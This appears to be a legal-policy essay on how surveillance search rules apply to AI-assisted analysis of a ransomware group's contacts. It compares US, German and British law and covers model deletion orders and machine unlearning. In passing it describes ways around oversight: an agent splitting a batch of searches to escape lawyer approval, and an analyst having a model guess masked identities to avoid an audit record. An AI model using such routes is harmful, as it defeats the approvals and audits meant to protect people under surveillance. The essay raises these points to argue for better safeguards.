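An analyst reads the profile of account 212, which probably belongs to an American, and asks the assistant what else this person has been discussing, without typing a name. If the assistant searches the raw messages for account 212, it has used a term to retrieve raw data, which makes this a US person query. If an earlier search has already loaded the messages, the agency could say that the assistant is only examining existing results, as it might have said of a filter. If the assistant answers from the finished profile,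 the query rules don't apply.

The analyst sees the same kind of answer each time and may not know where it came from. A workable rule would either require the assistant to record which source it used or treat every follow-up question about a probable American as a query.

Next, the analyst asks for everyone who seems to be bargaining over a ransom. This is a semantic search, which matches meaning instead of exact words. A language model converts the question and each message into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then returns the messages whose lists are closest to the question's. A message that reads "we're a small clinic and can't afford that" could come up even though it doesn't contain the words "bargaining" or "ransom".

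Just Security warns that this kind of search can reach a particular American without anyone entering an identifier, and that a model can write and refine its own search terms. This gap is serious, but the query standard narrows it by covering every search of raw data, whether or not the search names an American. Under that standard, a search for victims of a foreign ransomware group would probably be allowed, but one for supporters of a political candidate would not.

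A semantic search would not trigger the protections written only for US person terms, such as advance approval, the individual record of the term and the full Justice Department audit. Searching this way for a candidate's supporters would break the rules, but an auditor would be much less likely to see it.

Some descriptions are specific enough to count as US person terms. "The manager of the clinic in this Ohio town that was attacked on 3 May" identifies one person, while "clinic managers" does not. Other questions could match one American or many, depending on what is in the database, and the person asking can't know which until the results arrive.

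In the third use, nobody asks about or searches for an American. The analyst asks for a summary of the group's activity during the past week, and the assistant adds that one of the group's contacts seems to be sending false invoices to small businesses. That contact is the American whom the police ask about in request (b). If the assistant worked only from results it already had, it probably ran no new query under the input-based definition.

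A human analyst who noticed the invoices while reading would be in the same legal position. The assistant would notice such things more often, because an analyst reads a small part of the file and forgets most of it, while the assistant can read every message each night and mention anything that looks suspicious. At the NSA, an automatic summary would lose the processing exemption as soon as it appeared on someone's screen. The summary would still not clearly be a query, because no one used a term to retrieve anything. Minimization rules would limit who else could see the American's name, but the analyst would already know it.

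In the fourth case, the assistant is one of several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It sends the list of 300 accounts to a second agent, which is supposed to find out more about each one. Handing over the list retrieves nothing from the raw data, so the rules on sharing apply. If the second agent then looks up each account in the raw messages, it runs 300 queries. The NSA case suggests that these would count even though no person typed them. At the FBI, a lawyer must approve any batch of searches, and an agent should presumably not be able to avoid that requirement by running the 300 searches one at a time.

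The second agent could also compare the list with public donation records, as the official wants in request (c). This would not involve raw surveillance data, so it would not be a query, but it may be the most harmful use of the map. How software could track a list as it moves between agents is a separate technical question.

### Defining a search by its term, its result or its effect

The existing rules on searches for Americans start from the input, the term someone enters. Rules could instead start from the result, and count any search that returns an American's information. They could also start from the effect, and count any case where software singles out a particular American for a person's attention or acts on information about them. The table applies all three approaches to the map, and adds the case of an official who looks up a political rival in the raw data and finds nothing.

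| Use | By term | By result | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question about account 212 | Yes, if the assistant searches for the account | Yes, if it finds anything | Yes, if the answer reveals something about the person |
| Search for people bargaining over a ransom | Usually no | Yes | Yes, once specific Americans appear |
| Summary that mentions the false invoices | No | Yes | Yes |
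| List of 300 passed to a second agent | Only when the agent looks up the accounts | Only when a lookup finds something | Only when someone sees the findings or an agent acts on them |
| Lookup of a rival that finds nothing | Yes | No | No |

The input test has the advantage of working before the search, when a lawyer can read the term and the reason for it and refuse. It also catches improper attempts that fail, such as the lookup of the rival. But it misses Americans whom the software finds without anyone asking for them. Officials will still want to look up particular people, and the test will still cover those searches. Restore the Fourth (2026), a campaign group, therefore goes too far in arguing that AI makes the question of a warrant for each query look outdated.

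A test based on what a search returns would cover far too many searches. Foreign targets often write to Americans, so a large share of ordinary searches for foreigners would count as searches for Americans, and staff would soon treat the extra paperwork as a formality. Staff also couldn't apply the test in time to get advance approval, because they don't know what a search will return until they run it.

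An effect test comes closest to addressing the harm that worries people, which is the government picking out someone it had no reason to examine. The reported 2026 ruling on filters points in this direction, as does the argument in *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* that the validity of an automated action should depend on whether a human can observe it. Human observation alone would be too narrow a test for AI agents, though, because an agent could put 300 people on a watchlist without showing anyone their messages. The NSA's phrase about affirmative use without human inspection is a better starting point because it already covers something like this.

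Another possibility is to define a query by whether the searcher aims to find a US person's information, however the software retrieves it. Liza Goitein of the Brennan Center has proposed this definition, according to The American Prospect (2026). It would cover filters and semantic searches meant to find Americans. It would probably not cover the summary that mentions the invoices, because the analyst was not looking for a US person's information.

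No single test covers every row of the table, so an agency would probably need two. It could keep the input test for advance approval and add an effect test for whatever the software brings up unasked. The assistant could mask probable Americans in its answers by default and reveal an identity only after the analyst requests it and gives a reason. That request would name a specific person and leave a record for auditors. This proposal is modeled on the masking of intelligence reports, and no published evidence shows how well it would work. Just Security points out that a language model can sometimes work out a masked person's identity from the surrounding details, so an analyst who wanted to avoid the record could ask the assistant to guess.

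## When a new purpose needs a new approval

Once lawyers agree that something counts as a search, they must settle who has to approve it. An agency that wants to check the other 299 profiles for false invoices might argue that the original approval covers any use of the map, or that its own lawyers can approve the check. Or it might have to ask a judge. American, German and British law differ on who must approve new uses of intercepted messages and police data, and applying any of their rules to the ransomware map is an argument by analogy.

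### One approval for the whole program

The surveillance court judges the collecting, keeping and searching of messages together, as one program. It reasons that the foreign target has no Fourth Amendment rights while abroad. The Americans who write to the target do have those rights, but the amendment forbids only unreasonable searches, so the court weighs the intrusion on them against the government's interest in national security. The limits on targeting, sharing and searching all count in the government's favor. On this view, an analyst who searches the messages for an American under the approved rules is using the program as the court expected and needs no warrant.

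Croner (2025), in *EDNY Opinion in Hasbajrami Undermines FISA 702*, defends this approach and points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) reaffirmed it in April 2023, after an appeals court had disagreed. The FISC again found the search rules constitutional in its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), two months after a New York judge published a ruling against warrantless searches.

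A court that judges the program as a whole can still rule against the government. Judge Boasberg used this method in 2018 when he found that the FBI's searches made its procedures unconstitutional. This kind of review can also bring a new purpose before a judge. In 2024 the NSA revised its rules for using Section 702 data to vet foreign travelers. The surveillance court appointed outside lawyers to argue whether the revised rules were lawful, then approved them, according to ODNI (2025).

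A yearly judgment about a program covers only how it works on average. Good deletion rules may help justify the program, but they do nothing for an American whose name an agent searched without a good reason. No judge considers that person's case unless it ends in a prosecution, which is rare.

### United States v. Hasbajrami

The opposing answer comes from a terrorism case in New York. In September 2011, federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident and therefore a US person, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. He was in prison when the government disclosed that some of its evidence derived from Section 702. The trial court let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again but kept the right to appeal that refusal.

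In December 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed with the government that agents who lawfully intercept a foreigner's email need no warrant when an American turns out to be at the other end. But it treated a later search of the collected emails for that American as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that must itself be reasonable.

The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement for Certain FISA 702* (2026) sets out the judges' reasons. Other courts had already held that lawfully taking an object does not always justify searching it later. Collection under Section 702 was also so broad that the judges compared it to a dragnet, and a search lets agents assemble a great deal of information about an American whom the law forbade them to target. The judges thought it mattered whose files the FBI was searching,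 since looking through its own records is closer to ordinary police work than drawing on another agency's much larger store. They did not decide whether a warrant was necessary, and sent the case back because the record contained almost nothing about the searches.

Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall of the federal district court in Brooklyn ruled in December 2024, and a redacted version of the *U.S. v. Hasbajrami Opinion* (2025) came out on 21 January 2025. She first reasoned that if a search for an American is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, the ordinary rule applies, and the government needs a warrant unless it can show that an exception covers the search.

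She relied heavily on *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2014 that police who lawfully take a phone from someone they arrest still need a warrant to look through it. The original justification for taking an item limits what officers may do with it, and they need a new justification to go further. Otherwise, she wrote, the government could build up a store of Americans' messages and search it "on demand without limitation".

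The government argued that the foreign intelligence exception applied. Courts have recognized this exception where a search has a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and where getting a warrant would probably delay the collection of urgent information. DeArcy Hall accepted that the searches met the first condition but found that they failed the second, because the government never explained how getting a warrant would have hindered it. Agents had searched for Hasbajrami dozens of times, in some cases over months. The messages were already in a government database, unlike a live conversation, which can be lost if no one records it in time. In an emergency, the Attorney General could also have authorized surveillance at once and applied to the surveillance court afterwards.

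She added that the searches would have been unreasonable even if the exception had applied. She again counted the thin record against the government, which had mostly failed to identify the search terms or what they had returned. She acknowledged that a fuller account might have changed the result.

### Why the evidence stayed in

Hasbajrami won the constitutional argument but lost his motion to suppress the evidence. Courts usually exclude evidence from an unconstitutional search to discourage the police from conducting more of them, but they make an exception when officers reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. In 2011 the agents had followed procedures approved by the surveillance court, so DeArcy Hall thought excluding the evidence would deter little.

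FISA also has its own rule on excluding evidence from unlawful surveillance. DeArcy Hall held that it did not help Hasbajrami because he alleged a breach of the Constitution, not of the statute's standards. ACLU and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union and Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025) argues instead that the statute requires exclusion whenever the searches were unlawful, whatever the agents believed. If DeArcy Hall is right, a defendant can establish that a search was illegal and still not have the evidence excluded, at least until there are enough rulings for agents to know that such searches are illegal.

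The ruling is narrower than many accounts suggest. DeArcy Hall limited it to this case, said that such searches do not always need a warrant, and declined to judge the current rules, which Congress had changed considerably since 2011. But it is broader than the query rules in one respect. Those rules cover only raw data, whereas she thought minimization made no difference, because a minimized email is still an American's email. By analogy, an agency could not avoid her test just by calling the ransomware map a finished product, at least where the map quotes people's messages. It is less clear whether the test would apply to a score or profile that quotes no messages.

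The Second Circuit heard Hasbajrami's second appeal on 28 April 2026, according to ACLU (2026). He challenged only the decision to admit the evidence, so the judges could resolve the appeal without ruling on whether the searches required warrants. Even if they ruled that warrants were required, the Congressional Research Service explains, the surveillance court could keep approving warrantless searches while trial courts under the Second Circuit excluded what those searches found.

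### The arguments over the ruling

Klein objects that *Riley* concerned the arrested person's own phone, while the Section 702 database belongs to the government. The people whose messages are in it can't open or delete them. He adds that an analyst could lawfully have read each message when it arrived, and that nobody regains a right to privacy in an email an intelligence officer has already read.

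The point about ownership is weaker than it seems, because police who copy a phone's contents onto their own computer also own the copy, and *Riley* would mean very little if copying were enough to avoid it. The point about reading is stronger, but it applies only to messages that somebody has read. ACLU and EFF cite the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's finding that NSA analysts do not review most of what the agency collects, and that many messages remain unread until a search retrieves them. They also suggest that DeArcy Hall, whose result they support, may have misunderstood this, because she described the review as compulsory.

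An AI system could complicate this argument, because an agency whose model reads every message on arrival might claim that it has already reviewed them all and that later searches reveal nothing new. Nobody seems to have tested that claim in court.

Croner thinks DeArcy Hall applied police law to intelligence work. The FBI used the search results to apply for intelligence surveillance of Hasbajrami, not for a criminal wiretap, and its rules already required each search to be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. DeArcy Hall didn't weigh that requirement, which is a real gap in a ruling about whether the searches were reasonable. But the FBI misread the requirement for years, so the requirement alone would have been weak evidence that these searches were proper.

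Both sides also cite how many judges have agreed with them. Croner calls the Hasbajrami rulings the only ones to treat a search as a separate event. Just Security's *Myths and Facts About Section 702 Backdoor Searches*, a reply to Croner from the Brennan Center, reports that all four judges on ordinary appeals courts who have addressed the question rejected the surveillance court's view. Three of them heard Hasbajrami's appeal, and the fourth dissented in another case. Four trial judges accepted the surveillance court's view. The numbers are small partly because the government failed for years to tell defendants that it had used Section 702 against them.

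The Brennan Center also notes that the surveillance court usually hears only from the government. The court repeatedly approved the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. After the program became public, three ordinary courts reviewed it. Two held it unlawful, although one of those decisions was later reversed on other grounds, and the third doubted its legality. This is a good reason not to treat the surveillance court's long experience as decisive.

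### What a warrant rule would involve

In 2024 the House of Representatives came within one vote of requiring warrants, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches*. The leading proposals would let an agent run a search and see whether an American had been in contact with a target, but would require a court order to read the messages.

If the FBI applied to the surveillance court every time a search returned something, it would file roughly 2,100 applications a year at the 2025 rate. In 2023 the court's 11 judges, who also have duties on other courts, issued 352 individual surveillance orders under the original FISA. Croner concludes that they could not handle the additional applications.

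Just Security expects far fewer applications, because agents often search at the very start of an investigation, when they have too little evidence to persuade a judge. This answers the objection about workload, but only by accepting that agents would lose many searches. Supporters of a warrant think the FBI should not be reading Americans' mail on so little evidence, while Klein thinks this is when a search is most useful. They disagree about how much suspicion should be required before a search, and better statistics on court workload wouldn't settle that.

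Victims are the hardest case for a warrant rule. A hacked clinic is not an agent of a foreign power, so the FBI could not get an order under the 1978 act. The Brennan Center replies that the FBI can seek an ordinary criminal warrant where it has evidence of a crime, use the emergency exception, or ask the victim for consent. Consent works well when the FBI knows whom to ask, but in request (a) the cybersecurity staff are still trying to identify the victims.

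### The ban on searches only for evidence of a crime

In 2024, Congress barred the FBI from searching Section 702 data if the search is designed solely to find evidence of a crime. It chose this narrower rule instead of requiring a warrant for each search.

The statute has two exceptions. One allows a search that could help prevent a death or serious injury. The other, which often benefits the person on trial, allows searches for material that the government must preserve or hand over in a court case, for example to a defendant.

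The surveillance court held in September 2024 that the statutory ban applied only to data collected under certifications submitted from 2024 onwards. The FBI had written its new procedures to cover older data as well, according to ODNI, and the court approved them. A rule in the FBI's procedures therefore protected the older data, and the government could ask the court to change that rule without going to Congress.

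The word "solely" weakens the ban. An agent may not search for a shopkeeper's name solely because they suspect the shopkeeper of fraud, but the ban no longer applies if the agent can also give a plausible foreign intelligence reason. The search must still meet the ordinary query standard.

### Germany: could the state collect the data again?

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court developed a different test in April 2016, in a case about the anti-terrorism powers of the federal criminal police. The judges asked what the data was for, rather than whether a search of stored data counts as a new search.

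The authority that collected the data stays within the original purpose if it uses them for the same task and to protect the same interests. It can follow up a lead from an old wiretap, for example, without showing that the original danger still exists. Any other use changes the purpose and needs a basis in law. The legislature may allow such a change only if the new purpose is important enough that the constitution would permit the state to collect the data again by comparably intrusive means. The data must also provide a specific lead.

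Suppose police tap a phone to prevent a bombing and learn that one caller is planning a kidnapping and another has been stealing from a supermarket. They can use the first conversation to stop the kidnapping, because the state could tap a phone for that purpose. The state could not tap a phone over petty theft, so police can't use the second conversation to investigate the stealing. The court set a stricter rule for data from bugs in homes and secret searches of computers, where every new use must also meet the original standard of danger.

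The court extended this approach to domestic intelligence agencies in 2022, in a case about Bavaria. These agencies can watch people on less evidence than the police need. The court held that they may pass what they learn this way to prosecutors only for particularly serious crimes, and only when specific facts support the suspicion. American law has no equivalent limits in the case of the clinic manager's unreported cash, so the NSA could send evidence of it to law enforcement however minor the offense.

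In another ruling on the federal police, in October 2024, the court found that the rules for keeping suspects' data in a shared police database for possible later use were partly unconstitutional. The rules set no adequate threshold for storing the data, and having once been a suspect was not enough to justify storing it.

The German test is attractive for AI outputs because an official can apply it without deciding whether a summary is a search. Its main weakness is that the fresh collection is hypothetical, so no officer has to apply to a judge, and the officer who wants the data will often be the first to decide whether the test allows it. A specific lead may also be a lower standard than the original collection required. Two judges dissented in 2016 because they thought the majority was replacing the legislature's judgment with its own in far too much detail.

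### Germany: analysis as a separate intrusion

Comparing reuse to collecting the data again may be wrong when software combines many old files, because the result may be something that no single act of collection could have produced. Germany's Constitutional Court considered this problem in February 2023. Hesse's police linked their databases through a platform built on software from the American company Palantir, and Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis but had not yet used it.

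The court held that automated analysis of stored data interferes with the rights of everyone whose data goes into it. Part of the harm comes from the change of purpose, which the 2016 test covers. The analysis itself also causes harm because it can produce new knowledge about people, including those the police had no reason to look at.

The seriousness of the intrusion depends on the data and the method. Matching a few records by name is fairly mild. Searching unlimited data for patterns and rating how dangerous people are is far more serious, and the judges singled out self-learning systems as a particular risk. If the law permits a serious intrusion, the police may carry it out only to protect especially weighty interests, such as life or liberty, and only when they can point to a sufficiently specific danger. A legislature that wants a lower threshold must write limits on the data or the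 methods into the law.

The two laws did neither properly. They let the police run analyses to prevent listed crimes before any specific danger existed. The court struck down Hamburg's provision. It gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own and restricted its use until then.

States have continued to pass such laws. Hesse amended its provision in 2023, Bavaria gave its police similar powers in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg did so in November 2025. The federal interior ministry drafted a bill for the federal police in 2025. The Society for Civil Rights, a campaign group that helped bring the 2023 case, has also challenged the laws of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia.

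Of these rulings, this one comes closest to the ransomware map, because it treats making the map as an intrusion in itself. This is difficult in practice because lawmakers must describe permitted methods in a statute, while the software changes with every update. A rule that allows "matching" and forbids "profiling" won't help much if the same model does both.

### Britain: a list of permitted purposes

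In Britain, a warrant for bulk interception specifies the operational purposes for which staff may later select material to examine. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues the warrant and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it. The purposes come from a list kept by the heads of the intelligence agencies. A minister must approve each purpose on the list, and each must be more detailed than the act's general grounds, such as national security. Adding a purpose to a warrant normally requires approval from both the minister and a judicial commissioner.

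This system comes closest of all to literally requiring a new approval for each new purpose. But the act also lets a warrant specify every purpose on the list. If warrants routinely do that, the list still limits the agencies as a group, but the permitted purposes barely differ from one warrant to another. The public can't check whether this happens because the list is secret, although a parliamentary committee receives a copy every three months.

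British law has a second safeguard relevant to the American dispute. Staff generally need a separate warrant, again approved by a judicial commissioner, to select the content of messages by searching for someone known to be in the British Islands. Britain, a close ally, therefore already requires something like what Croner considers unworkable. The comparison is imperfect because the British test is necessity and proportionality rather than probable cause, one warrant can cover a group of people, and the rule does not protect metadata in the same way.

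### The three requests under each test

The table assumes that the agency holds the map and the messages behind it. Request (b) takes two columns because the police want both the one profile that an analyst found by accident and a search of the rest.

| Test | (a) Find and warn the victims | (b) Send the one profile | (b) Check the other 299 | (c) List the donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court | Yes, under the approved search rules | Yes, as evidence of a crime | No | No for raw messages, unclear for the finished map |
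| US ban on crime-only searches | Not affected | Not affected | No | Not affected |
| Hasbajrami | Yes, with a warrant, consent or real urgency | Probably yes, if no new search found it | Only with a warrant, which the facts don't support | No, if it involves searching messages |
| German re-collection test | Probably yes | Probably no | No | No |
| German data-analysis ruling | Yes, if a law permits the method and the danger is serious and specific | Adds nothing to the test above | No | No |
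| British operational purposes | Yes, if a listed purpose covers cyberattacks, with a warrant to pick out people at home | Only if the fraud counts as serious crime | Only if a listed purpose covers it | No |

Every test allows request (a) in some form, but the approval required varies greatly. Under the surveillance court's approach, an FBI lawyer could approve the searches. Under Hasbajrami, staff might have to persuade a judge that an attack was under way and that delay would harm the victims. That shouldn't be difficult if a clinic's files were locked that morning, but it would be much harder if the clinic had paid its ransom a year earlier.

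The tests differ most in their results for the single profile. American law is permissive once an official has seen evidence of a crime. The German rule for intelligence agencies would probably keep the profile from prosecutors, because sending false invoices to small businesses is unlikely to count as a particularly serious crime unless the fraud is large and organized. In Britain, the result could depend on how much money the suspect had made.

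Request (c) fails nearly everywhere, though sometimes for weak reasons. The ban on crime-only searches does not cover a list of donors, since donating is not a crime. Hasbajrami protects private messages, and a clerk who matches 300 names against public donation records may not need to open any. The German tests work better here because they cover both the use of data and the analysis itself.

### When the purpose is "national security"

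All these answers apply to an approval that stated a narrow purpose. Suppose instead that the approval had let the agency use the map "for national security purposes", and that the senior official now describes request (c) as an inquiry into whether a hostile criminal group is influencing an American campaign through its donors.

Under the surveillance court's approach, the new description sounds like foreign intelligence, the approved program's purpose, so only the requirement for specific facts about each person blocks the new use. The FBI analyst who searched for campaign donors gave a similar reason, but it justified the search for almost none of them.

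Under Hasbajrami, the official meets the first condition of the foreign intelligence exception almost automatically. DeArcy Hall thought there could be "no legitimate debate" that searching this data went beyond ordinary law enforcement. The exception then depends on urgency, and the Congressional Research Service reports that commentators worry the government will find it easy to say that a warrant would take too long. ACLU and EFF have a similar concern about foreign intelligence, which they call "a vague, expansive category". The ban on crime-only searches is even easier to avoid, since one national security reason shows that a search for fraud is not solely about crime.

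An official can avoid the German re-collection test altogether if the original and new purposes are both described as national security. The official can then say that the purpose has not changed, so there is no need to imagine collecting the data again. The Constitutional Court partly guarded against this by tying the purpose to a particular authority, task and protected interest, so a general label should not be enough. The 2023 ruling's requirement of a weighty interest would have no effect, because national security is always weighty, but its limits on data and methods and its requirement of a specific danger would still apply.

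Britain requires more detail in direct response to this problem. In 2015 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that the certificate then in force described the material staff could examine in very general terms. An entry such as "threats from hostile cyber groups" would be more detailed than "national security" but might still cover the official's request.

When a purpose is broad, the conditions that still limit reuse are mostly those that don't depend on the purpose, such as specific facts about a person, a real emergency, or a ban on using certain data. An approval for an AI task could include some of these and also state its purpose narrowly. For the ransomware map, it might say that the agency may identify accounts in contact with this group to disrupt its attacks and warn its victims. The cybersecurity staff could then go ahead with request (a) without a new approval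 of purpose, while the police and the senior official would have to ask for one. However, the drafter would need to think of the victims beforehand, and a purpose that is too narrow will make staff seek permission for things nobody would have refused.

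## Results built on results: tracing and deleting derived outputs

Even a carefully worded approval limits only the results that someone can trace to it. The agency in the ransomware example could forbid every use of the map except disrupting the group and warning its victims, but a year later another office might still be relying on something made from the map without knowing where it came from. Rules written for intercepted messages, which don't change after collection, handle such derived results badly.

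### How an output differs from a message

An output can make a claim that none of its sources contain. Suppose the profile of account 212 describes its owner as a likely supporter of a particular candidate. She never mentioned the candidate in her messages, and the system inferred her support from the newsletters she forwarded and the town she seems to live in. The FBI tells its staff to take particular care with information about Americans' politics, but someone reading her messages would have found no such information in them.

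Such guesses are often wrong. If 30 of the 300 probable Americans support the candidate, and the system flags 80% of supporters and 10% of everyone else, it will flag 24 supporters and 27 non-supporters.

Rewording can hide an output's origin. Account 212 also has a score of 87 out of 100 for closeness to the group. An analyst sends the score, without the profile, to an office that vets people for government jobs, and a clerk there records it as "elevated cyber risk". A search for the original wording would miss that record. The new wording also changes the meaning, because the score measured contact with the group. A clinic manager who bargained over a ransom for two weeks could easily score higher than an accomplice who sent three short messages.

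Deleting an output achieves little if someone can produce it again. Anyone who still has the system and the messages can rerun the task with a changed instruction, asking it to rank the accounts by likely support for the candidate instead of closeness to the group, and can regenerate the new list each time they delete it. The retention limit on raw messages prevents this only after five years or more. Until then, the agency needs to control the instructions as well as the files, at a minimum by logging every run.

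An engineer can also build an output into a program. Suppose an engineer uses the 4,000 accounts to train a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories, to estimate whether the owner of any new account has ties to a ransomware group. The classifier may contain no names or messages, and it could be small enough to email. A bank that ran it on its customers would be using what the agency learned from the map to judge people who were never on the map.

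### Extending purpose limitation to trained models

The German scholars Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, an ethicist and a lawyer, want the law to cover this last case. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) starts from a hospital whose psychiatric patients volunteer their records and voice recordings for research. The researchers train a model that predicts depression from a person's voice. An insurer then gets the model and runs it on callers to its hotline.

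The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the purposes for which an organization may use personal data. But it does not cover anonymous data, and a model trained with the right techniques can count as anonymous. The hospital could therefore pass on the model freely. The GDPR would apply again when the insurer used the model on a caller, but the original purpose for the patients' data would no longer bind the insurer. Callers might also be unable to get insurance without consenting.

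Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. An organization could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone training a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to be able to prove what those purposes were. The insurer could not use the hospital's model directly or as a component of a larger model that never displays the predicted illness, and it could not train its own model on the hospital's data for this purpose.

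Before training or reusing a model, an organization would have to trace where the data came from and assess how else people might use the model, including in ways it did not intend. If it found a high-risk use, it would have to register the model with a central authority, which would list the model in a public database. Anyone wanting to offer such a model for free download would have to wait for the authority's decision. Instead of allowing the download, the authority could require hosted access, under which outsiders send requests to the model but never receive a copy, and the creator is responsible for whom it lets in.

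Under these rules, the bank could not use the ransomware classifier. Whether other government offices could use it is harder to say, because the agency had two purposes. It collected the messages for foreign intelligence but got approval for the map to deal with one criminal group. If the first purpose controls reuse, the classifier could serve almost any intelligence task. A version of the proposal for approved AI tasks would need to tie the model to the narrower purpose. It would also need its own statute, because the two scholars want to fit their scheme into the EU's AI Act, which exempts systems used only for national security.

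An older objection to purpose limitation is that the most valuable findings in large datasets are often ones nobody was looking for. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule applies to what people do with the finished model, and that patients will stop volunteering data if it ends up with insurers. This reply works well for medical research but is less convincing for commercial data. As Funta and Kohlenz point out in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, companies rarely collect commercial data to train models. Applied strictly, the rule would stop a great deal of ordinary training.

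In heise online's interview *AI models*, Ruschemeier conceded that there is no constitutional basis for regulating anonymized data. The state has to justify a ban by pointing to a harm, and anonymized data doesn't generally cause one. She also said that datasets are much harder to regulate than models, because models need certain infrastructure and can't suddenly appear everywhere. The infrastructure argument is reasonable for the largest systems, but an engineer could train a simple classifier on 4,000 accounts using a laptop.

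Another weakness of the proposal is that whoever trains a model makes the first assessment of its risks, and the model enters the register only if that assessment finds a high-risk use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticize the GDPR for a similar problem, since it lets organizations that want to reuse data judge for themselves whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The FBI long defended its own searches, which is a reason to have someone other than the trainer assess a model's risks.

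### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has the most experience of trying to get derived outputs deleted. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete that data. According to a review in Jotwell, the order also covered "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from the data.

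In a 2021 case, the FTC acted against Everalbum, a photo storage app company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Under the *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company had 30 days to delete the photos of people who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete its face embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent a face, unless the person had expressly consented to them. Any model it had developed "in whole or in part" from users' biometric information also had to be deleted within 90 days. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

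The company could keep anything a government agency asked it to keep, as long as it described the material to the FTC and deleted it once the obligation ended. The exception is sensible for a photo company, which might hold evidence for a trial. The same wording would be nearly useless in a rule for intelligence agencies, because the body that wanted to keep the model would itself be a government agency.

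CyberScoop counted five cases by mid-2023, including one against Amazon's Ring, which had to delete algorithms derived from customers' videos it had unlawfully reviewed. The FTC then extended the remedy to a case where the main complaint was about how the company used the system. It accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition in its shops without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches. The law firm Mintz (2024) reported that the proposed settlement covered the images and any models "derived in whole or in part" from them.

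Christina Lee, a legal scholar, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that deletion is often the wrong remedy, and that regulators should separate harm done in creating a model from harm done in using it. Under this distinction, deletion is appropriate if an engineer trained the ransomware classifier without approval. If the agency trained it within the approval and another office misused it, the agency can stop the misuse and keep the lawful tool.

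Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, criticizes the words "in whole or in part". He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must destroy a model if any fraction of its training data was unlawful, even if that data contributed nothing to the model's value or to any harm. He thinks the FTC's cases so far were plausibly reasonable. No court had ruled on the remedy when he wrote, and he wants judges to consider how culpable the company was, whom deletion would hurt, and whether a milder remedy would work. Milder remedies will appeal more to judges as models get bigger and more expensive, but they will usually let the company keep some benefit of the violation.

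Deletion can also come very late. OkCupid, a dating site, gave users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. Clarifai deleted 3 million photos and the face recognition models trained on them in April 2026, after OkCupid settled with the FTC, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, told a congresswoman's office that it had not shared the data with third parties. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use, and deleting them does not undo any identifications they had already made.

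The public mostly has to take the company's word that the deletion happened. The Everalbum order relied on the company's sworn statements, and Reuters reported that Clarifai itself certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. The FTC can demand records and interview employees, but a copy on a former employee's drive would be very hard to find. The company also may not know which models to delete. *Explaining model disgorgement*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that a developer without a documented trail of its training data has "tripped at the starting line".

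The FTC may be losing interest in ordering companies to delete data and algorithms. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people see such deletion as among "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The commission still ordered an education technology company in June to delete unnecessary information after a breach affecting more than 10.1 million students (Mealey's, 2026, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*).

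### Whether a model can forget

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the effect of particular training data without destroying the whole model. The dependable method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, but this can be extremely expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to adjust a finished model so that it behaves almost as if it had never been trained on the data.

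Many unlearning studies use TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model's information about them can come only from this training data. Researchers train a model on all 200, apply an unlearning method to a few, and then ask it questions to check whether it has lost the information about those few and kept the rest.

*BLADE* (2026), which introduces a method of that name, compared eight methods on a small language model that had to forget 1% of the material. The researchers ran each method five times and had another AI model grade the answers. They combined the grades into a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both forgetting the chosen authors and answering well about everything else:

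| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| BLADE | 0.97 |
| PDU | 0.83 |
| NPO | 0.64 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.59 |
| Four others | 0.22 to 0.49 |

Training normally adjusts a model to make the right answers more likely, and gradient ascent reverses this for the material the model should forget. Nearly all the low-scoring methods left the rest of the model's knowledge largely intact, but the model still revealed much of what it was supposed to have forgotten.

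BLADE's result is impressive, although its own developers ran the comparison. They then retrained the adjusted models on the forgotten material for one pass to see how much came back. Both BLADE and PDU did worse on this test.

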